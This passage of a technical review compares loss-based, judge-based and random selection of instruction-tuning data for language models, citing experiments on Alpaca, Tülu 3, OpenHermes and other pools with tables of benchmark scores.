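The comparisons with a larger random subset all assume that more random data would help, but sometimes it wouldn't. If a tenth of the pool is wrong, a developer who trains on more of it also trains on more errors, and once they have used the whole pool, they have no more data to add. In the experiments by Ivison and colleagues, some subsets beat the full pool, so spending the selection budget on more examples would have made the model worse. In that case, a developer should weigh the cost of selection against the value of a better model, because extra training is not a useful alternative.

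Sachdeva and colleagues identify two situations in which scores that take more compute are easiest to justify. One is removing the worst data to outperform training on the full pool. The other is keeping only a small share of the pool, where each choice matters more. When they kept 60% or more, methods that use less compute performed nearly as well as Ask-LLM. When they kept 10% and used a 7-billion-parameter judge, an 800-million-parameter model performed about as well as they would expect from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on all the data. Both models in that comparison would process the same number of training tokens, so selection improved the model without shortening training. A smaller model that performs like a larger one also takes less compute each time someone uses it, a saving that a budget for selection and training leaves out.

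The expense is even easier to accept when the pool is small. A company could pay about $450 to have the most expensive judge in the table write 1,000 tokens about each of 20,000 customer-support conversations of the same average length. A person spending two minutes on each conversation would need more than 650 hours to read them all.

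## Direct comparisons on small pools

Few researchers have trained models on data chosen by a loss and on data chosen by a judge under the same conditions. Those who did mostly used pools of 10,000 to 300,000 examples, and most were introducing their own method and used other researchers' methods as baselines.

### Early comparisons on Alpaca

Zhou and colleagues made an early comparison between selection by ChatGPT and LoBaSS, the loss-based method that became DavIR. They fine-tuned the original LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on 3,000 Alpaca examples chosen by the drop in loss, and on the 9,229 that ChatGPT had graded highest for AlpaGasus. GPT-4 compared the resulting models' responses to 800 prompts from five test sets, and people compared them blind on 100 of the prompts. The models trained on the loss-based selection did better at both sizes.

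The researchers used ChatGPT's selection as published in AlpaGasus, so the two subsets differ in size as well as selection rule. Their significance tests didn't include this comparison. The small subset also doesn't suit every model. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, 3,000 examples chosen by DavIR gave a win rate of 10.8% on AlpacaEval, compared with 10.6% for 3,000 random examples and 18.3% for the full pool.

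Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, beat ChatGPT's selection by choosing the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses, a rule that needs no model. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on these examples and compared it with a copy trained on the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT graded highest. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on long responses on 67.7% of 1,030 test instructions and the other model on 15.8%, with ties on the rest. ChatGPT had given most of the long examples a grade of only 3.5, so selecting by its grades would have excluded them.

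The result was much weaker on Evol-Instruct, a better pool of 70,000 examples whose instructions a language model had made progressively harder. The model trained on the longest 1,000 examples won on three of the five test sets, tied on one at 36% each, and lost on one by 33% to 36%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when most of the pool is good, even ChatGPT's grades lead to fairly good examples.

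In *Arena Learning*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave the judge more information by showing it answers from several models. They first trained Mistral-7B on 10,000 conversations, then had it and three stronger models answer further instructions. Llama 3 70B compared the answers in pairs, judging each pair in both orders. When Mistral lost, the instruction went into the next training set with the winner's answer as the response. On MT-Bench, which uses a ten-point scale, this method scored 0.25 points higher than selection by clustering and 0.11 higher than selection by tagging. The gaps are small, and some of the benefit may come from the winners' answers rather than the choice of instructions.

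### Perplexity, IFD and judges on one pool

The most useful table comes from a 2025 paper by Yang and colleagues on rewriting low-graded data. To show that rewriting beats selection, they ran more than ten selection rules on the same pool with the same training settings. They had no obvious reason to favour either perplexity or AlpaGasus over the other, although two of them had also helped develop DS2.

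Each rule chose 54,888 of 123,786 examples. The perplexity rule kept the examples with the highest perplexity under Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, regardless of which model was being trained. AlpaGasus used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table gives average scores on MMLU, GSM8K, BBH and TyDiQA (questions in nine languages). For the first two trained models only, the average also includes TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

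| Training data | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no fine-tuning) | 46.1 | 46.5 | 59.7 |
| All 123,786 examples | 45.7 | 51.8 | 65.2 |
| Random choice | 48.3 | 54.7 | 66.9 |
| Highest perplexity | 45.4 | 52.4 | 65.7 |
| IFD | 42.2 | 49.8 | 59.4 |
| IFD computed with GPT-2 | 45.6 | 54.2 | 64.7 |
| AlpaGasus | 48.8 | 52.3 | 63.9 |
| DEITA | 44.8 | 55.8 | 65.9 |
| DS2 | 48.5 | 55.8 | 66.6 |
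| Longest examples | 42.7 | 57.0 | 65.8 |

All three loss-based rules did worse than random selection for every fine-tuned model, and IFD did worst of all the rules tested. The judge-based rules did better, but even DS2, the most consistent of them, never beat random selection by more than 1.1 points. AlpaGasus beat random selection by half a point for Mistral but did two to three points worse than random for the other models.

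Some of these differences may be due to chance, because Yang and colleagues trained each selection baseline only once. They did repeat eight other runs with a second random seed, and pooling those repeats gives a standard deviation of about 1.1 points for an average score. With that much variation, two single runs on equally good data would differ by more than about 3 points only one time in twenty. This estimate is rough, and a few runs varied much more. With the full pool of about 300,000 examples, Mistral scored 60 on MMLU with one seed and about 45 with the other.

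By this standard, the gap between IFD and random choice (4.9 to 7.5 points) is real. DS2's lead over perplexity was 3.1 points for Mistral, 3.4 for Llama and 0.9 for Qwen, which is borderline. Most of the other differences between a judge and perplexity are too small to interpret.

The pool also put the judges at a disadvantage, because Yang and colleagues had removed every example with a corrected GPT-4o-mini grade of 3 or more before any of these tests. Ties made this worse, because GPT-4o-mini gave its highest remaining grade to 55,530 examples, and AlpaGasus drew 54,888 of those at random. DEITA's quality scorer gave a 3 to all the single-turn examples it graded, so DEITA's ranking depended mostly on its complexity score.

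The same paper also compares training on the 131,247 examples with corrected grades of 3 to 5 against training on a low-graded pool of about the same size. The averages were 50.3, 56.0 and 68.0 for the high-graded examples and 45.7, 51.8 and 65.2 for the low-graded ones, so the grades do help identify useful data. But the experiment didn't include a random or high-perplexity subset of the full pool, so it can't show whether loss would have separated the data equally well.

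Almost all of Qwen's improvement over the untuned model came from TyDiQA, where fine-tuning on random data raised the score from 25.3 to 65.4. On the other three benchmarks, Qwen averaged 71.1 before fine-tuning and below 69 afterward with every selection rule. Qwen's scores therefore mostly reflect how well each subset taught a question-answering format and how little it hurt performance on the other benchmarks.

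### The effect of one worked example

At the AAAI conference in 2026, Jiang, Li and colleagues, in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, introduced a loss-based score and compared it with two judges. For each example $(x,y)$, the method finds the most similar other example in the pool, $C$, and puts it in the prompt as a worked example. The score, called the Model Instruction Weakness Value (MIWV), is the resulting change in loss:

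$$\mathrm{MIWV}(x,y)=L(y\mid x,C)-L(y\mid x).$$

If a response has a loss of 1.2 without the worked example and 1.5 with it, its MIWV is 0.3. The rule keeps the responses with the highest values, on the reasoning that a model that does worse even with a similar example to copy must lack the skill. A high value can also mean that the pool contains nothing similar, so the worked example only distracted the model. Jiang and colleagues count that as an advantage because such responses add variety to the subset.

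This rule is nearly the opposite of the in-context approximation, which favours examples that become *easier* when the prompt contains trusted data. The two rules use different prompts, so both could work, but the explanation for at least one is probably incomplete.

Each model was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fine-tuned on examples chosen from Alpaca. GPT-4 compared its answers to 218 test prompts with those of a model trained on all 52,002 examples. A score of 1 means that the two models won equally often, and each net win adds 1/218. The scores are averages of three runs.

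| Selection rule | 1% of pool | 5% | 10% | 15% | Minutes to select |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIWV | 1.119 | 1.211 | 1.178 | 1.234 | 85 |
| IFD | 0.794 | 0.853 | 0.761 | 0.927 | 161 |
| IFD computed with GPT-2 | 0.972 | 1.133 | 1.101 | 1.193 | 8 |
| SelectIT | 0.954 | 1.073 | 1.151 | 1.183 | 184 |
| DEITA | 1.009 | 1.092 | 1.032 | 1.013 | 282 |
| AlpaGasus | 0.982 | 1.028 | 1.119 | 1.170 | 120 |

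MIWV came first at every subset size. With 218 prompts, the sampling error of a single score is about 0.06. MIWV's lead over AlpaGasus was 0.14 and 0.18 with the two smallest subsets, but about 0.06 with the two largest. IFD computed with GPT-2 and AlpaGasus were practically tied at three of the four sizes. At 15%, they differed by a net five prompts.

Some of the baselines also look weak. IFD lost to full-data training at every size here, although the original IFD paper reported that Llama 2 did better on IFD's selection than on the full pool. IFD's results also depend on how the method is set up. In a separate test by Jiang and colleagues with the original LLaMA and 1% of Alpaca, replacing IFD's clustering step with retrieved worked examples raised its score from 0.939 to 1.017. AlpaGasus has a different problem at 1%, where it must choose 520 examples from the thousands that share its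 top grades.

This is common and legitimate. Researchers naturally spend more time tuning their own method than the ones they want to beat, and a baseline designed for one subset size may do badly at another. As a result, a method's first comparison, run by its inventors, tends to make it look better than it is.

### Open-ended and fixed-answer tests

*InstructDiff* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested selection rules in four subjects, so its results can show whether the ranking of methods holds on questions with fixed answers. It used no outside judge, and the nearest equivalent is SelectIT, in which pretrained models grade the examples.

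Their own method starts by fine-tuning a copy of the trainee on a random tenth of the pool. It discards the examples whose loss changed the most or the least favourably between the two models, a tenth of the pool at each end. It then ranks the rest by the change in entropy:

$$\Delta H=H_{\text{base}}-H_{\text{tuned}}.$$

Entropy measures how spread out a model's next-token probabilities are, and it doesn't depend on which token actually comes next. A model that considers four tokens equally likely has an entropy of 1.39, while one that gives a single token 0.97 and three others 0.01 each has an entropy of 0.17. InstructDiff averages the entropy over the response and keeps the examples with the lowest $\Delta H$, the drop in entropy from tuning. In mathematics, tuning made the model less certain on these examples, and in general instructions it made the model only slightly more certain. The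 loss filter also helps, since removing it lowered the medical average by 5.6 points.

Each pool had 10,000 examples, and the rules kept 1,000 (2,000 for code). The fine-tuned model was Qwen2.5-7B for mathematics and Llama 3 8B for the rest. Language models graded AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the general tests. The other tests had answers that a program could check.

| Training data | Mathematics | General | Medicine | Code |
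|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no fine-tuning) | 12.61 | 0.81 | 47.87 | 39.6 |
| Whole pool | 27.05 | 4.93 | 53.14 | 43.0 |
| Random choice | 25.80 | 3.81 | 46.76 | 40.8 |
| Lowest perplexity | 27.04 | 5.66 | 49.81 | 40.3 |
| Highest perplexity | 22.83 | 5.63 | 50.50 | 39.7 |
| IFD | 21.99 | 6.52 | 44.59 | 37.1 |
| IFD computed with GPT-2 | 25.31 | 7.35 | 38.29 | 39.4 |
| SelectIT | 24.35 | 5.09 | 42.96 | 44.4 |
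| Longest responses | 18.78 | 6.98 | 38.85 | 43.0 |
| InstructDiff | 31.63 | 7.47 | 56.42 | 45.1 |

The ranking of the selection rules changes from one domain to another. IFD computed with GPT-2 was nearly the best rule on general instructions but among the worst in medicine, where it left the model almost ten points below its score before fine-tuning. Ordinary IFD beat random choice only on general instructions. SelectIT came second in code but did worse than random choice in mathematics and medicine. InstructDiff led this table in every domain, though in medicine keeping the examples with the highest entropy under the untuned model came close, at 57.03. That same rule scored only 21.63 in mathematics.

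Pool size can also change the ranking. In the 10,000-example general pool, IFD computed with GPT-2 scored almost twice as high as random selection. When Su and colleagues selected 10% of the full 52,000-example Alpaca set, IFD scored 6.61 and random selection scored 7.20. InstructDiff still led with 8.01.

The advantage of long responses also disappeared on benchmarks with fixed answers. Zhao and colleagues tested their Llama 2 models on four such benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The model trained on the longest responses averaged 54.1 and the one trained on ChatGPT's selection averaged 54.4, although GPT-4 had preferred the first model's responses by more than four to one. Jiang and colleagues compared MIWV on fixed-answer benchmarks only with full-data training. The model trained on the 10% of Alpaca that MIWV selected averaged 57.4, against 55.3 for the model trained on the full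 pool. It is not known how AlpaGasus would have done in the same test.

Two tests can disagree even when the same model grades both. In *CROWDSELECT*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) selected data from a pool of 100,000 instructions, each with answers from 19 models, and fine-tuned four models with 3 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 graded both tests, rating answers on MT-Bench and comparing pairs of answers on Arena-Hard. For all four models, IFD did worse than random selection on MT-Bench but better on Arena-Hard. For example, the base model Qwen2.5-3B scored 5.83 with IFD and 6.50 with random data on MT-Bench, but 74.5 with IFD and 72.9 with random data on Arena-Hard.

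That study also tested selection by tags, in which a language model reads every example and labels what the instruction asks for, but doesn't grade it. Selection by tags beat IFD in seven of eight comparisons. The researchers' own score beat random choice in all eight. It uses reward models, which learn to predict how highly people would rate an answer. The score favours instructions that most of the 19 models answer badly, that separate good models from bad ones, and that larger models answer better than smaller ones.

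### Response length

The responses in Zhao and colleagues' long subset averaged 257 tokens, compared with 64 in ChatGPT's selection, so the model trained on the long subset saw four times as much text in the same number of examples. That model also wrote longer responses to the test instructions, averaging 225 tokens, compared with 100 for the model trained on ChatGPT's selection. An evaluator's bias toward long responses could therefore account for some of the preference.

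Using two small Gemma models, Zhou and colleagues found rank correlations of −0.69 and −0.76 between average loss and length on Alpaca. Keeping the examples with the highest loss therefore tends to favour short ones. IFD and MIWV tend to favour longer ones, because both rank storytelling and explanations high and single-sentence editing low. A comparison between perplexity and IFD may therefore partly be a comparison between short and long responses.

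Zhao and colleagues tried to remove this effect in two ways. In one, they prevented the Llama 2 model trained on ChatGPT's selection from ending a response before 150 tokens. GPT-4 still preferred the model trained on long responses, by 57.0% to 23.0%. But this is a weak control, because forcing a model to continue a response past its natural end probably adds padding.

In their second test, they prompted the Mistral-7B model trained on ChatGPT's selection to write several paragraphs and the one trained on the longest responses to use as few words as possible. Their answers then averaged 143 and 158 tokens, respectively. With GPT-4 as the judge, the longest-responses model's lead fell from 53 percentage points (67.4% to 14.5%) to 13 (45.4% to 32.0%). Length therefore seems to explain a large part of the result, although the researchers conclude that it doesn't. Asking for unusually short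 or long answers could also have changed their quality.

The InstructDiff experiments provide another check, because their AlpacaEval figures correct for length. The model trained on the longest responses had a corrected win rate of 11.0%, compared with 5.4% for random choice, 7.8% for SelectIT and 10.8% for IFD. The two best rules reached about 12.1%, roughly a point above choosing by length. The benefit of long training responses evidently survives the correction. A developer building a chat assistant should therefore check whether any scoring rule, based on a loss or a judge, beats choosing by length, which needs no scoring model.

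Long responses are a poor choice in other settings. Training on them gave the lowest mathematics average in Su and colleagues' table. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the longest examples were the best selection for Llama, but Mistral scored only 25.4 on MMLU after training on them, about the same as guessing among four options. That one benchmark accounts for the Mistral model's low average, since without MMLU it would have roughly matched the one trained on random examples.

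### When a judge also grades the result

Shared preferences between a judge and an evaluator can inflate the win rates of judge-based selection, but they can't explain why it sometimes lost. In the comparisons by Zhou, Zhao, Jiang and their colleagues, ChatGPT chose the AlpaGasus data and GPT-4, from the same developer, graded the models. Any shared preferences should have helped AlpaGasus, but it still lost. When Zhao and colleagues repeated their test with Google's PaLM 2 as the grader, the model trained on long responses won by 71.9% to 7.3%, a larger margin than with GPT-4.

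Wins for a judge deserve more suspicion. The clearest case is *Arena Learning*, where Llama 3 70B both picked the training data and graded models on WizardArena, the researchers' own test. Luo and colleagues defend the test by showing that its rankings almost perfectly match those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the responses. But those rankings cover models of very different strength, so the match doesn't establish that the judge is fair between two copies of Mistral when one was trained on answers the judge preferred. The MT-Bench gaps of 0.25 and 0.11 are better evidence, because GPT-4 normally grades MT-Bench.

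Yang and colleagues' results mostly avoid the problem, since TruthfulQA was their only benchmark graded by language models (two small ones, based on Llama 2). Leaving it out weakens AlpaGasus's results. With Mistral, its lead of 0.5 points over random choice becomes a deficit of 1.0. With Llama, it averages 54.4, compared with 56.1 for perplexity and 58.8 for random choice, so its tie with perplexity becomes a loss. Shared taste between the judge and the grading models may not explain AlpaGasus's gain on TruthfulQA, because IFD, which uses no judge, also scored well above random choice there with Llama. The benchmark rewards informative answers, which several selection rules may encourage. DS2 still leads perplexity without TruthfulQA, by 49.6 to 46.3 for Mistral and 58.6 to 56.1 for Llama.

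### Wins, losses and ties

The table counts each comparison above between a loss-based rule and a rule that relies on a language model's reading of the examples. Gaps below 1 point count as ties, except that the threshold is 0.05 for Jiang and colleagues' scores and 0.1 on MT-Bench. "Own" marks a method tested by its inventors.

| Study | Loss-based rule | Compared with | Wins–losses–ties for the loss | Larger than chance variation? |
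|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | DavIR (own) | ChatGPT's grades | 2–0–0 | Not tested |
| Yang and colleagues | Perplexity | AlpaGasus, DEITA, DS2 | 1–4–4 | Losses borderline |
| Yang and colleagues | IFD | AlpaGasus, DEITA, DS2 | 0–9–0 | Yes, in seven |
| Yang and colleagues | IFD with GPT-2 | AlpaGasus, DEITA, DS2 | 1–6–2 | Mostly no |
| Jiang and colleagues | MIWV (own) | AlpaGasus, DEITA, SelectIT | 11–0–1 | In some |
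| Jiang and colleagues | IFD | AlpaGasus, DEITA, SelectIT | 0–12–0 | Mostly yes |
| Jiang and colleagues | IFD with GPT-2 | AlpaGasus, DEITA, SelectIT | 4–1–7 | Mostly no |
| Su and colleagues | InstructDiff (own) | SelectIT | 3–0–1 | No spread given |
| Su and colleagues | Lowest perplexity | SelectIT | 2–1–1 | No spread given |
| Su and colleagues | Highest perplexity | SelectIT | 1–2–1 | No spread given |
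| Su and colleagues | IFD | SelectIT | 2–2–0 | No spread given |
| Su and colleagues | IFD with GPT-2 | SelectIT | 1–2–1 | No spread given |
| Li and colleagues | IFD | Tags | 0–6–2 | In some |

When their inventors tested them, loss-based methods had 16 wins, no losses and 2 ties. When other researchers ran loss-based rules as baselines, perplexity had 4 wins, 7 losses and 6 ties, IFD computed with GPT-2 had 6, 9 and 10, and ordinary IFD had 2, 29 and 2. Many of these comparisons share the same trained models, so they are far from independent, but the contrast is still too large to ignore. Either the newer methods are much better than the older ones, or much of their advantage comes from who ran the test. Only a comparison by researchers with no method of their own could show which explanation is right.

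The judges in these comparisons are also old. The newest one that any of the papers names for grading training data is GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

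## Tests on large pools and against random choice

The direct comparisons between losses and judges used pools of at most 300,000 examples, but developers often select from millions. Three studies tested loss-based rules on pools of 440,000 to 5.8 million examples: one by Ivison and colleagues, one by Xia and colleagues, and *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* by Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026). In most of these tests, the rules did worse than random choice. These results weaken the case for selecting by loss, but they don't show whether judges would do better, because none of the studies tested a separate LLM judge.

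### From 200,000 examples to 5.8 million

Ivison and colleagues used each rule to choose 10,000 examples from their full pool of 5.8 million, and then to choose 10,000 from a sample of 200,000. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the chosen examples and averaged the scores over seven benchmarks.

| Selection rule | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |
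| Middle loss | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Random, drawn uniformly | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, drawn evenly from each source | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Embedding similarity (trainee's internal states) | 46.4 | 50.5 |

All three loss-based rules did worse with the larger pool, even though it contains everything in the smaller one. A likely reason is that 10,000 examples are 5% of the small pool but only 0.17% of the large one, so the rule selects examples with more extreme losses. Suppose 1% of all examples are garbled and have the highest losses. The small pool then holds 2,000 of them, which would fill a fifth of the subset. The large pool holds 58,000, enough to fill the subset almost six times over. The rule that keeps the middle of the ranking avoids this problem, and it lost only half a point.

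Choosing a larger share of the big pool did not raise the loss-based rules' averages above that of a uniform random draw. With 326,000 examples, or about 6% of the pool, the averages were 36.6 for highest loss, 41.3 for middle loss and 35.7 for IFD, compared with 44.5 for the uniform draw. IFD's very low score on SQuAD pulls down its average. Without that benchmark, IFD averages 38.9, compared with 38.3 for the uniform draw and 40.8 for the balanced one. SQuAD's scoring compares the words of an answer with a short reference, so it penalises a correct answer inside a long sentence. Ivison and colleagues saw this in pilot runs and added worked examples to the prompt, but a model trained on chatty answers may still have given them.

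The loss-based rules appear to measure the difficulty of single examples, but in effect they also favoured particular sources. IFD chose unusually many conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats with ChatGPT that makes up less than 2% of the pool. The highest-loss rule chose unusually many examples from FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks. This fits the AlpacaEval results, where the IFD model did very well and the highest-loss model scored only 5.6.

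The comparison with embedding similarity is uneven because that method uses examples of the target task and the loss-based rules do not. For each benchmark, it had between 8 and 500 sample questions with answers, separate from the test questions. For each sample in turn, it added the most similar example left in the pool. In the 10,000-example tests, it also built a separate subset for each benchmark, so its average comes from seven specialised models. The highest-loss rule uses the same ranking for every task. Part of the gap therefore comes from having examples of the target task.

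Ivison and colleagues tested how much this knowledge mattered by replacing the benchmark samples with requests from Arena Hard when choosing 326,000 examples. The average fell only slightly, from 50.9 to 50.4. They then repeated the test on the data behind Tülu 3, choosing 939,000 of 4.8 million examples to train Llama 3.1 8B. Embedding similarity averaged 76.1 with benchmark samples but 67.3 with Arena Hard requests, compared with 74.7 for balanced random choice. The method can therefore do much worse than random choice when its sample questions don't represent the tasks that matter.

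The choice of embedding model also matters. With NV-Embed-v2, which led a ranking of embedding models at the time, the average fell from 42.7 on the small pool to 41.6 on the large one. With an older model called GTR, it rose from 42.1 to 46.4.

### Synthetic examples and real conversations

Xia and colleagues selected 10,000 examples from each of two pools. OpenHermes 2.5 has just over a million examples from 16 sources, most of them machine-written. The English part of WildChat has about 440,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. The researchers excluded outside judges because of the cost.

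They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B, both from 2024, and drew five random subsets for each combination of pool and model. The table gives averages of six scores from five benchmarks. SelectIT is the method in which pretrained models grade the examples.

| Training data | OpenHermes, Qwen2 | OpenHermes, Llama 3 | WildChat, Qwen2 | WildChat, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no fine-tuning) | 52.9 | 43.2 | 52.9 | 43.2 |
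| Whole pool | 59.7 | 57.2 | 61.7 | 54.6 |
| Random, range of five draws | 57.0–59.3 | 51.6–54.0 | 58.5–59.6 | 52.8–54.4 |
| Highest loss | 54.0 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
| Longest examples in each cluster | 58.2 | 56.2 | 58.6 | 55.5 |

On OpenHermes, the highest-loss rule did worse than the worst random draw for both models. On WildChat, it beat all five random draws for Qwen2 and fell within their range for Llama 3. The rule's effect evidently depends on the pool, and where it helped, the gain was small.

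Qwen2's poor result on OpenHermes came entirely from mathematics. Its GSM8K accuracy was 55.0% after training on the highest-loss examples, compared with about 82.6% after training on random examples and 72.4% before any fine-tuning. On the other five scores, it averaged 53.8 with the highest-loss data and 53.2 with random data. Llama 3's poor result was spread across more of the scores.

The researchers then sorted OpenHermes into clusters of similar examples and took the highest-loss examples from each cluster. Qwen2's GSM8K accuracy recovered to 81.1%, which suggests that ranking by loss without clustering had left out most of the useful mathematics. The overall average rose from 54.0 to 57.2 for Qwen2 and from 47.6 to 52.5 for Llama 3. This closed most of the gap with random selection, which averaged 58.1 and 53.0, but did not beat it. For IFD, clustering helped Llama 3 but not Qwen2.

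Xia and colleagues concluded that variety matters more than quality in a large pool, but none of the scores they class as measures of quality (the loss, IFD, a gradient method and SelectIT) uses a strong model to check whether a response is correct. SelectIT, the closest of these to a judge, fell below the random average in all four settings, by 0.1 to 2.2 points. Its graders had only up to 8 billion parameters, though, so its results are weak evidence of how a strong judge would perform.

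They also report that no rule beat random choice by a statistically significant margin. Their test seems to pool each rule's scores on different benchmarks, which range from roughly 35 to 80, so it would probably miss a gain of two points. The spread among the five random draws is more informative. With Llama 3 on OpenHermes, the best and worst draws differed by 2.4 points, which is as large as many published gains over a single random baseline.

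### A curated pool of two million

Shu and colleagues worked with the two million examples used to fine-tune Ling 2.0, a family of language models from Ant Group. They trained a 16-billion-parameter model and averaged scores on four benchmarks over five runs. To select examples with middle loss, they sampled from the 30th to the 60th percentile of perplexity.

| Training data | 3.5% of the pool | 5% of the pool |
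|---|---|---|
| Middle loss | 81.87 | 82.49 |
| Random choice | 82.58 | 82.55 |
| Embedding similarity (Ivison and colleagues' method) | 82.60 | 82.28 |
| Embedding similarity after whitening | 83.96 | 83.86 |
| Longest responses | 74.24 | 74.53 |

Training on the whole pool gave 83.25. Middle loss did slightly worse than random choice with the smaller subset and about the same with the larger one. Shu and colleagues didn't test highest loss or IFD.

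Whitening, their own contribution, addresses a weakness in ordinary embeddings. Nearly all texts share some large components, which make unrelated examples look alike. Take two-number embeddings of (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, is 0.98 because the shared 10 dominates. Subtracting the average embedding, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Whitening does this for the whole pool and also rescales the vectors so that their dimensions are uncorrelated and equally variable:

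$$\tilde e=(e-\bar e)\,W.$$

Here $e$ is an example's embedding, $\bar e$ is the average embedding, and $W$ is a matrix the researchers calculated from 500,000 examples. They kept 512 or 1,024 of the original 4,096 dimensions.

The 1.4-point gain over random choice is probably overstated. Shu and colleagues describe choosing training examples close to the benchmark's own test questions, though not to the answers. Ivison and colleagues avoided this by using separate samples. Shu and colleagues also tried two numbers of dimensions and reported the better result.

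The older embedding method used the same test questions but only matched random choice. Ling 2.0's developers had already balanced the pool across subjects, so a random subset probably covered the benchmarks well. In Ivison and colleagues' pool, one source supplied about 70% of the examples, so selection had more imbalance to correct.

Choosing long responses worked well for Llama 3 in Xia and colleagues' tests but poorly in Shu and colleagues' tests, especially on the reasoning benchmark BBH, where it led to a score of 57.7, compared with 78.4 for random choice. Shu and colleagues cut training examples off at 2,048 tokens, so many of the longest responses presumably lost their endings, including the final answers.

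### Judges against random choice

*MIG* (2025) comes closest to testing a judge on a large pool. It introduces a selection rule based on information gain and compares it with DEITA, whose scorers imitate ChatGPT's grades. When DEITA chose 50,000 of a million examples, the trained model averaged 47.1, compared with 44.3 for random choice and 49.2 for the whole pool. DEITA's gain over random choice was 3.8 points on tests of human preference and 1.7 on tests with objective answers. When it chose 6,000 examples from a pool of 306,000, it led random choice by only 0.3 points.

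This is some evidence that grades can still help when the pool is large. But DEITA's similarity check and its preference for long examples may account for part of the gain. *MIG* also tested IFD on the Tülu 3 data, where IFD averaged 51.1 and random choice averaged 51.8.

Diddee and Ippolito compared an LLM judge with random choice on four pools of 15,000 to 196,000 examples. They fine-tuned the original LLaMA in more than 60 configurations and used GPT-3.5 to grade examples, as AlpaGasus does. Neither the judge nor IFD nor choosing the longest responses consistently beat random choice on AlpacaEval. DEITA did, although its lead shrank as the subset grew from 5,000 to 10,000 examples. Random choice came last on MMLU alone but was competitive over a set of seven tasks. Selection also sometimes cost more than training on the whole pool.

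A stronger judge, DeepSeek-V3, did better in the experiment by Li and colleagues, where choosing answers by its grades generally beat choosing at random. As they added lower-graded answers, the trained model first improved, then got worse, and recovered only when the subset became large. They interpret this to mean that quality matters most when data is scarce and that more data can later make up for lower quality. If so, a judge's advantage should shrink as the subset grows. But their data was all mathematics and science questions, so the pattern may not hold for a mixed pool.

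### Coverage as an explanation

A possible reason for random choice's strength is that it preserves the pool's variety. Pandia and colleagues tested this idea with five scores that rank examples by difficulty:

- Perplexity, with the highest values counted as hardest.
- Confidence, the average probability that the model gives the correct answer over several passes of training. Low confidence means a hard example.
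- Variability, the amount by which that probability changes from one pass to the next.
- Variance of gradients, which measures how much an example's gradients change during training.
- Pointwise usable information, which compares a model trained on questions and answers with one trained on the answers alone. A low value means that the question helps little in predicting the answer.

All the scores except perplexity require training on the whole pool before selection, and the last requires doing so twice. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on the hardest examples by each score, selecting between 1% and 75% of three multiple-choice datasets that covered social situations, common sense and reading comprehension. Random choice was often the best method, and was rarely far behind when it wasn't.

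To measure coverage, they represented each example by the trainee's internal state and sorted the pool into clusters. If $P_j$ is the share of the pool in cluster $j$ and $Q_j$ is the share of the subset, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_j P_j\log\frac{P_j}{M_j}+\frac12\sum_j Q_j\log\frac{Q_j}{M_j},\qquad M_j=\frac{P_j+Q_j}{2}.$$

The divergence is zero when the subset has the same proportions as the pool. Suppose the pool has four clusters of equal size. Using natural logarithms, a subset with shares of 30%, 20%, 25% and 25% has a divergence of about 0.0025, while a subset split equally between two of the clusters has a divergence of about 0.22. Since the result depends on the number of clusters, Pandia and colleagues averaged it over many clusterings.

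Random subsets had the lowest divergence from the pool on every dataset, with both models and at every subset size. Across selection rules and subset sizes, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy was between −0.71 and −0.90, so subsets that resembled the pool more closely usually produced more accurate models.

Subset size can affect both coverage and results, so this correlation doesn't show that coverage caused the better results. A subset with 75% of the pool almost has to resemble it, and it also gives the model far more examples than a 1% subset does. Even if coverage had no effect, mixing subsets of different sizes could produce a strong negative correlation. The paper doesn't report the correlation separately for each size, which would help. High difficulty scores may also pick out wrong answers, which would lower accuracy for a reason other than coverage. Pandia and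 colleagues leave the question of cause to later work.

Their clustering method provides better evidence because it changes coverage directly. To choose 1,000 examples, it sorts the pool into 1,000 clusters and takes one example at random from each. On the three question-answering datasets, this did about as well as random choice and occasionally better. The coverage explanation predicts this result, because a random subset of a fairly uniform dataset already covers it well. In a second version, the researchers took the most difficult example from each cluster, measured by perplexity, which kept coverage roughly constant. This did not improve accuracy, and reduced it with some of the smallest subsets.

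Another test used a 50,000-example sample of Tülu 3, which covers many more subjects. The table shows results from fine-tuning OLMo 2 7B, averaged over subsets of 1%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 25%. HumanEval tests whether a model can complete short programs.

| Selection rule | MMLU | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest perplexity | 61.5 | 40.9 | 26.8 |
| Variance of gradients | 60.8 | 46.7 | 31.8 |
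| Random choice | 61.5 | 48.5 | 34.5 |
| One example per cluster | 62.3 | 48.9 | 35.4 |
| All 50,000 examples | 62.2 | 48.5 | 45.9 |

The low averages for selecting the highest-perplexity examples come largely from the smallest subset. A model trained on the 500 examples with the highest perplexity scored 11.5 on BBH and 6.5 on HumanEval, while one trained on 500 random examples scored 47.4 and 30.8. With 25% of the data, the gap on BBH disappeared, but the model trained on high-perplexity examples still scored six points lower on HumanEval.

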